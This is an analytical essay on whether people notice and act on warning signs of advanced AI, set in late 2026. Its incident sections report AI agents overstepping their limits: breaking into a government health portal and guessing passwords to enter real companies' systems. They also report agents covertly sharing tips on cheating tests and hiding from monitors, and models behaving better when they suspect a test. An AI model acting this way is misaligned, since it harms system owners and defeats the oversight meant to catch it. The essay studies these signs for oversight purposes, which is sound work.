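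Someone who smells gas can go through all five steps alone, but a company may divide them among several people. An engineer may notice a problem, a safety team may judge how serious it is, and an executive may decide whose job it is. Another team may then design a solution for a product manager to put in place. The response can therefore fail at the handovers between steps as well as at the steps themselves. Suppose everyone does their own part, but each of the four handovers has a 10% chance of failing because a report is vague or nobody reads it. The company will then respond only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

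This makes it risky to say that a company "noticed" something. It is better to ask who knew and whom they told. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that organisations could require developers to write down several possible risks before choosing which capabilities or safety mechanisms to work on. This is meant to stop them from considering only the risks that come to mind first, but a written list would also help the next department.

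The two situations also differ in how long people have to respond. The students in the smoky room had six minutes, while a government that dismisses one warning sign about AI will probably see others. Grace (2021), who researches the future of AI, pointed out in a discussion of fire alarms for AGI that people can choose when to act as the evidence gradually builds up. A failure at one step therefore need not be final, since a bystander who misreads one sign can reconsider when another appears.

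But Albayrak-Aydemir and Gleibs expected that people would be less likely to recognise an emergency the longer it seemed likely to last, because they may come to see it as unfortunate but chronic. A series of alarming AI incidents, each without lasting damage, could have the same effect. Repeated signs give people more chances to respond only if they judge each one afresh.

A slow emergency also needs a lasting response. A student who reports smoke has finished helping, but a developer that adds a safeguard has to maintain it for later systems, possibly under different managers. A developer that passes the fifth step one year can therefore fail it the next.

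### What if there is no emergency?

Latané and Darley designed their experiments so that any sensible observer would think it right to help, but people disagree about whether AI presents an emergency. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to treating AGI, or a superintelligence that exceeds people across most domains, as inevitable. If AlgorithmWatch is right, some people who seem to have stopped at the second step have correctly judged that there is no emergency.

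*Red teaming existential risk from AI* suggests that intelligent experts might be wrongly alarmed because they combine a general foreboding about the future with motivated reasoning. It cites the psychologist Tali Sharot's finding that people are often optimistic about their own lives but gloomy about society. These tendencies might explain the experts' alarm if it is mistaken, but they aren't evidence that it is. Anyone who makes money from AI also has a motive to play down the risk.

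Davies and Roy-Stang's review likewise includes biases that can make people worry too little or too much. People may underestimate the danger of extinction because nobody can remember such an event. They may overestimate the danger from AI after seeing many frightening headlines, or underestimate it after hearing companies repeat that their products are safe. Using the five steps only to explain away people's calm would be a mistake.

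False alarms can also do harm. De Vries imagines people putting off a heat pump because the neighbours would laugh if global warming turned out to be a false alarm. Hodder and Martin (2009), in *Climate crisis?*, list larger disadvantages of calling climate change an emergency. Doing so may push other important issues aside and steer a movement towards government action and away from building long-term public support. It may also make citizens feel powerless because the problem seems too big.

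Raising the alarm could do much less good if people feel powerless. *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior* found that people who believed they could affect climate change were more likely to see their energy use as a moral matter and to intend to save energy. An alarm that convinces people there is an emergency may therefore make them feel less responsible for it if it also convinces them that nothing they do will matter.

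False alarms could also lead people to ignore later warnings, though Schubert has argued that this "cry wolf" effect would be smaller than one might think. If he is right, the main harms of a false alarm are the direct ones, which depend on what people do in response.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the emergency is real, *B* the net benefit of responding if it is, and *C* the cost of responding if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

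*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit of responding to a real emergency is 99 times the harm of responding to a false alarm, as it might be for an inspection, a response is worthwhile when the chance of an emergency is above 1%. If the benefit and harm are equal, as they might be for a long halt to all development, the chance has to be above 50%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of an emergency can therefore be right to want an inspection and oppose a halt.

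The five steps can be useful without settling whether AGI is near or dangerous. The test is whether a bystander responded as the available evidence justified. This test is easier to apply to warning signs about conduct than to those about capability, because people who disagree about AGI can still agree that a company should find out why its agent disobeyed an instruction.

### Five kinds of bystander

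The five-step model follows a single bystander, but in a society roughly five kinds of people could respond to a warning sign about AI, and they see different evidence and have different powers. For example, Davies and Roy-Stang point out that leaders and managers are probably best placed to build protections against bias into an organisation's decisions, while members of the public can mostly change only how they take in information.

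The kinds of witness overlap, since an outside expert may advise a government and a developer's employee can also vote. Leaders and their staff need separate rows because the person who first sees a sign often lacks the authority to act on it.

| Bystander | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' leaders | Internal test results and incident reports, if staff pass them on; the company's plans and finances | Delay, limit or withdraw a system; pay for safety work; warn governments and other developers |
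| Developers' staff | Raw results and odd behaviour, often before anyone else, but perhaps only in their own part of the company | Fix a fault, report it to managers, refuse to do the work, resign or tell outsiders |
| Governments | What developers publish or have to disclose, and what officials find in their own tests | Require tests and disclosure, restrict systems, make rules for several developers at once, negotiate with other governments |
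| Outside experts | Published results and released systems, and unreleased systems when a developer allows it | Check developers' claims, explain the evidence, design tests and safeguards, advise those with authority |
| The public | News reports, the products they use, and changes at work | Vote, campaign, complain to representatives, stop using a product |

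## Are the signs noticed by people who could act on them?

A bystander can miss a warning sign of AGI if whoever saw it kept it quiet, if the available tests can't detect it, or if the bystander's attention is elsewhere. Each problem needs a different remedy. Laws that make companies report incidents address the first and harder tests address the second, but neither helps if a minister's staff haven't read the email about the sign.

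### Signs that stay inside companies

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching Australian medical spending broke into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, the agent retrieved public and non-public files from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

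OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. That was 84 days after the event. (The count mixes American and Australian dates, and on either calendar alone it was 83.)

| Stage | Time it took |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery of it | 54 days |
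| From the discovery to OpenAI's email | 30 days |
| From the email to the agency's first look at it | almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

For the first 54 of the 84 days, the evidence was in OpenAI's records, but nobody had looked. OpenAI found it only by going back over what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs, and then took another 30 days to tell anyone. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government had missed the intrusion too.

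The warning then went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks by then, though that doesn't show that Altman knew.

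Google's case took even longer to become public. In May, the Israeli security firm Irregular tested Google's Gemini on a task about a fictional company, and the model had internet access it shouldn't have had. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to get into the real company's service. It got into two more companies using login details it found in public online records. Irregular told the affected AI developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google confirmed the case on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it.

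Google said it had not needed to announce the incidents, because Gemini stopped itself each time before doing further damage and the safety checks had worked. It had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. This defence is reasonable if each case is considered alone. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's tests, and outsiders need to know about the incidents at all four developers to see that they share the problem.

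Some signs go mostly unnoticed even though anyone could see them. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board for tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by the agents, and roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent then posted a workaround for the others. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

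What the public heard seems to have depended on how OpenAI classified each incident. OpenAI treated its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July as a security incident and says it disclosed the attack the next day. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* explains that the company treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning a model's failure to follow human intentions. Basing disclosure on this distinction makes sense for a security team, which protects systems from harm. It works badly for people watching for signs of AGI, because secret coordination between agents is informative even when it does no damage. OpenAI has since published a voluntary disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months.

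These cases can't show how long a typical sign stays hidden, because they leave out signs that are still secret. But disclosure can be faster. In August, OpenAI published findings from a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, including that one of OpenAI's models had reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed.

### Models that outsiders can't see

The most capable systems are often unavailable outside the company that built them. OpenAI says that an internal-only research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* discusses another internal model, built for long tasks, that misbehaved while OpenAI staff were using it. An outside expert could have tested every product on the market without having access to either model.

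Capability signs can stay hidden in the same way. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included. An expert who saw no acceleration may therefore have read the public evidence correctly.

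### A measuring stick that is too short

The best-known instrument for capability signs is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is

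*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This doesn't mean that the model works for two hours or can do everything a person does in that time.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the task set it used until late 2026, because that set has too few tasks that long. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model succeeds at 80% of them. Its horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, is then longer than any task METR has tested, so the estimate depends on how steeply the success rate falls where there is no data. The same test results are compatible with a horizon of 64 hours if the steepness,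 *k*, is 1, and with 256 hours if *k* is 0.5.

The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Some models get no estimate because METR's capacity is limited, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip a release or measure it late.

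Even below the ceiling, the scale isn't uniform. Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

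In November, METR tried to extend the scale in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

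Performance on longer and less well-defined tasks is harder to measure. Few people will spend months on a task just so METR can time them, and no program can check whether an evaluation is useful, so somebody has to read it. The old ceiling on measurement mainly hid how fast models were improving. From a reading of "at least 16 hours", a government can still learn that a model can do long pieces of technical work, but not whether the next model is slightly better or ten times better. Whether success on such tasks predicts success in real work is a matter of interpretation, and Naam doubts that it does in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

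### Models that recognise a test

People also need tools to notice warning signs in a model's conduct. Developers often check on a model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons step by step. According to Nolan, OpenAI found in its evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, that this text reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before.

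Models can also do more without writing down their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought at between 8 minutes and an hour. The range is wide because Astra gets nearly every test question right. From data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median prediction was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. A monitor that reads only what a model writes can miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

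A test of conduct can also fail because the model recognises it as a test and behaves well for that reason. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

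In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, models often wrote that they thought they were being tested, and they acted covertly less often when they believed this. Apollo and OpenAI could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had voiced suspicions of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. That figure counts only the suspicions the model put into words, so the model probably suspected a test more often.

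The reverse mistake, taking a real situation for a test, may be more dangerous. Google's Heather Adkins said that Gemini had believed the real companies' websites were part of its test. If models learn that most odd situations are tests, clean test results become weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere, and the models may also interfere with real systems they would otherwise have left alone.

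### Where people's attention goes

Most people have heard of AI. The Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how much they had heard or read about it (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Across those countries, a median of 34% answered "a lot", 48% "a little" and 14% "nothing at all". In another Pew survey, of about 5,000 American adults in early 2025, 34% said they had used ChatGPT.

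These figures are only an upper limit on how many people have noticed a warning sign, because someone who has heard a lot about chatbots and homework gives the same answer as someone who has read about an agent breaking into a government website. Using a chatbot does little to reveal such signs, because users see a released model with its safeguards on, while the agent that entered the Medicare portal was unreleased and running without those safeguards.

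Legislators' attention is easier to judge by their actions. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. In Australia, the Medicare documents became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. These legislators were paying attention but lacked information. They are also among the most interested members of their legislatures, so their actions are weak evidence of how much attention other members pay.

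Inside a company, signs are hard to notice because there are too many runs for people to read. Suppose a monitor checks a billion runs and flags one in 10,000 as odd. Reading the 100,000 flagged runs at ten minutes each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Stricter filters flag fewer runs but miss some real signs. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

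OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He credited this with a warning to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is one case, and the account is the company's own.

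### Duties to report

Governments can reveal hidden signs by making developers report incidents. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, does this, as do the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. New York's RAISE Act will follow in January, and Australia is preparing its own law.

| Place | Deadline for a report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
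| European Union | From 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | In force since August 2025 |
| New York | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Australia | Not yet set | Proposed |

The deadlines run from when the developer discovers an incident or concludes that one has occurred, so they don't shorten the time it takes to reach that point. If a 15-day rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 26 August, 69 days after the event, or within 57 days under a 72-hour rule. Such a rule may also give a company a reason not to look, since it has nothing to report until it finds something. A duty to report therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI recommended both in its final report, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also proposed barring regulators from using some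 of what companies disclose to penalise them.

A bigger gap is in what the laws cover. SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, but it covers a loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured, and the Medicare agent injured nobody. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered the wiki incident or others like it. According to HeadTopics, the Medicare agent broke no Australian law.

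The Australian remedy is also less advanced than the headlines suggest. Under the 18 recommendations that the government accepted on 10 November, officials would consider requiring companies to report at once when a model goes rogue, but there is no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the country "will make it mandatory". The government did not release the findings behind the recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so other countries can't learn much from the review.

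Reporting duties have so far revealed little to the public. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but only after the press had broken the story, and it wouldn't say when the report had arrived. A confidential report may help the regulator that receives it without informing any other bystander. Outside researchers and journalists revealed the wiki and Gemini cases, and OpenAI's own review uncovered the Medicare breach.

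### Evaluators inside the company

A reporting duty covers incidents, but an evaluator who works inside a company can also look for warning signs in its models' capabilities. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR's researchers data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

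Inside access also let METR discount some alarming evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the employees had put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do.

The finding was new even to specialists at METR, who had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi. This is good evidence that embedded evaluators can alert people to signs they have missed, since the people they informed included some of the best-informed outsiders in the field.

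Readers of the report saw less evidence than METR did. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. If that is true, publishing them might have worsened the problem, but leaving them out means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR also depends on the companies' goodwill for access. David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing that access. The Australian committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access", and a legal right to it would make losing access less of a worry.

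### Who has noticed by now

Leaders of the largest developers can no longer claim not to know about conduct signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each acknowledged that their models entered systems they shouldn't have, so their leaders' action or inaction has to be explained at a later step. The same is true of the OpenAI employees who knew about the wiki, and of the Australian government since the middle of September. People who follow the news know that such incidents happen, but probably not how often.

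Outside experts and most governments still have trouble noticing a warning sign when it is a capability a company has not released. They learned how fast Anthropic was moving because it chose to let METR in, and they have no comparable account from inside its competitors.

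## Are the signs read as an emergency?

Someone who notices the signs can still take them for a series of minor faults or ordinary technical progress. The best-known explanation of why people might do this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, who argued in 2017 that there is no fire alarm for AGI.

### Yudkowsky's missing alarm

Yudkowsky thinks people who see smoke under a door hesitate mostly because they are afraid of looking foolish, though they believe it is because they aren't sure there is a fire. His evidence is that the same people walk out when an alarm rings, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, because most alarms are false. If uncertainty were what made them hesitate, they should hesitate more at the alarm.

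In his view, the alarm adds common knowledge. Everyone knows it is ringing, knows that everyone else knows, and so on, so nobody who leaves has to worry about being the only one who looks frightened.

His next premise is that AGI will have no such alarm, because people can dispute every sign that comes before it. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about how to play chess without general intelligence than about progress towards AGI. Sceptics can say the same of any later success. Yudkowsky expected leading researchers to accept that AGI was near only when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI's intelligence impressed them in ways that still seemed magical. He thought all of this would come too late to be useful.

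Yudkowsky doesn't trust experts to see AGI coming. He cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later. Famous cases like this can't show how often experts are surprised, but Yudkowsky also tried a test. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which programs then scored 50–60%. A paper that appeared soon afterwards reported up to 70%, which was still below that range but made the prediction look less safe.

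Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who waits for a clear sign will wait too long. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today.

### Grace's reply

Grace replied in 2021 that fire alarms don't put an end to hesitation even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm ringing, a participant who was alone jumped up to investigate, while those who sat with calm actors stayed in the room. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals even though they could hear the alarm. Both cases give Grace's reply some support, although the researchers never wrote up the rerun and Grace isn't sure why the diners stayed.

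Grace suspects that when alarms do get people out, it is mostly because they wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, or are backed by an authority, such as a university that will be angry with students who stay in bed. An alarm also gives nervous people a reason to leave that they can cite instead of their own fear. Alarms can do all of this without creating common knowledge.

According to Grace, concern more often grows through small exchanges. One person casually asks if anyone can smell something, another sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each remark makes it easier for the next person to be more serious, although a joke can also end the exchange. Concern can grow in a similar way across a society, but more slowly. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence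 was strong, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.

Grace also asks whether the calm group is the one making the mistake. Three people have more information between them than one, so if all three seem unconcerned, it may be sensible to stay. The students who said that the smoke wasn't from a fire were correct, which is a fair caution about experiments that use staged emergencies. But three people who look calm only because the others do provide less evidence than three independent judgments, and in the smoke experiment each student could judge what the others thought only from their faces.

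Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms, so if AI has no alarm, people could make one. Somebody decided how much smoke should set off a fire alarm, and somebody else made the rule that everyone has to leave. They did this when nobody could accuse them of panicking.

On the second step of the model, Yudkowsky seems right that what feels like doubt can be fear of other people's opinions, and that signs of capability remain open to dispute. Grace seems right that people can come to see an emergency even if no single sign convinces everyone. Yudkowsky's argument gives readers little reason to wait for anyone else, while Grace's gives them a reason to improve how people talk about danger.

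### Three reasons for staying calm

People who notice a warning sign but don't read it as an emergency may be misreading one another's reactions, may have good reasons for doubt, or may have something to lose if the danger is real. These explanations look the same from outside, but each calls for a different response.

| Reason for calm | What should change it |
|---|---|
| Social misreading: other people seem unworried | Learning that the others are privately worried |
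| Reasonable doubt: the evidence fits a harmless explanation | Better evidence |
| Motivated doubt: believing in the danger would be costly | A smaller cost, or a judge with nothing at stake |

Yudkowsky suggests a way to detect the first. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, but hesitates to support a policy because the date is uncertain. They should imagine that everyone else gives the same odds and agrees that the policy is right at those odds. If the hesitation disappears, it probably had little to do with the date. The test isn't perfect, since other people's agreement is also some evidence that the policy is good.

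People can greatly underestimate how many others share their concern. In a survey of about 6,000 Americans, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that 66–80% supported major climate policies, while people guessed on average that only 37–43% did. To find out whether the same is true of AI, pollsters have to ask people both how worried they are and how worried they think others are. People may also overestimate others' concern. When Grace asked followers on Twitter, a decent share said they felt pressure to be cautious more often than pressure not to be.

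Concern about AI was already common before the incidents of 2026. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. So anyone who thinks they are alone in worrying is wrong. But being "more concerned than excited" is much weaker than seeing an emergency, because the concern may be about jobs or homework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that worries about the pace of development grew louder after the attack on Hugging Face became public in July. This is a journalist's impression and doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

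Motivated doubt is the hardest kind to prove, since someone with a motive can still be right. A developer that wants to keep selling a model has a financial reason to treat the model's misconduct as a small fault, but one that wants investors has a reason to announce AGI early. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

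### The case that there is no emergency

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best general case for calm. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Somebody has to turn a new method into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work before it has much effect. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the layout. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, rules and caution slow adoption further. On this view, a jump in a test score is several slow steps away from an emergency.

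The argument is strong for jobs and economic growth, but weaker for dangers that arise before anyone adopts a product or reorganises a workplace around it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal model that customers could not buy, and METR attributed most of the speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own research.

A second argument is that AI systems do well on tests but badly in real life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has criticised the AI industry's claims for years, expected that even this impressive model would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and would do best where its answers can be checked. But the same post shows that a person can doubt AGI without doubting the danger. Marcus wrote "I doubt the world is ready", and he was unsure what new risks the model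 might bring because OpenAI had said so little about how it works.

A third argument comes from slower forecasts. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

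The institute itself has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a serious reason to doubt the forecasts, though perhaps not a decisive one. If Marcus is right that success on tests carries over poorly to real work, a panel could underestimate progress on tests and still be roughly right about AGI.

The slow forecasts don't clearly show that people can relax, either. An 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, and an even chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, give very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Russell's spaceship was due in thirty years, and a 40% chance of a landing within 24 years would also get people's attention. The forecasts do support using the time to prepare carefully, and being suspicious of anyone who says there are only months left.

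### An alarm that rang in September

A test called ARC-AGI-3 is close to an alarm built in advance. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released it in the spring of 2026 and said it would warn when true AGI arrives, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. François Chollet, who leads the work, said any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

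The test consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 environments, while the best AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The scoring punishes clumsiness. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

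(*h*/*a*)²

up to a maximum of 1. An AI that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A score near zero may therefore mean that a model can't finish the games, or that it finishes them only after a great deal of blundering about.

The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers. ARC Prize at first kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who wrote the harness. In tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness had scored 97.1% on a familiar environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

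OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two set-ups on the same day.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes it chooses to write | Its earlier hidden reasoning, and a condensed record of long sessions |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | about $26,000 | about $19,000 |
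| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after every move and keeps only its notes. With the adapter, it keeps its earlier reasoning too. People who take the test also remember what they were thinking, so the adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize also thinks a real AGI should be able to manage with only notes.

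OpenAI used the higher number and wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the test. A footnote said the company had changed two settings to better match real-world use, without aiming at this test in particular. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

ARC Prize called the result a step change but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, so it was surprised that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard than the one used at launch, which The Decoder describes as the second-best of ten first-time players. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the real world.

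The critics objected to different things:

- The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump.
- Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers. According to The Next Web, any developer can use the features it relies on. Both could be true, since a customer who can use those features with OpenAI's models can't necessarily add them to another company's.
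- Walsh told Information Age that the test measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence. He offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.
- Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought that nobody could settle the question, because AGI has no stable definition to measure against.

After Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but accused Marcus of raising the standard for AGI by asking for abilities that look more like superintelligence.

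Much as Yudkowsky predicted, the warning came and people argued about what it meant. Even on the standard harness, the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about half a year, so the dispute about the harness matters less than it seems to. Chollet had said beforehand that a rapid rise would be real progress, and nobody who accepted that in the spring had a good reason to dismiss the rise in September. But the test had been reported at launch as a warning of AGI itself, while the foundation says it had always been clear that a perfect score would not prove AGI. So there was no score whose meaning everyone had agreed on in advance, and no action was tied to any score.

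A warning about the same model's hacking abilities was more effective. Axios reports that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to do more safety testing after finding that these abilities might cross a threshold in its safety framework. Crossing that threshold called for action, while declaring AGI did not, at least according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said shortly before the launch that such a declaration has no significance and that AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term".

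### The Lemoine effect

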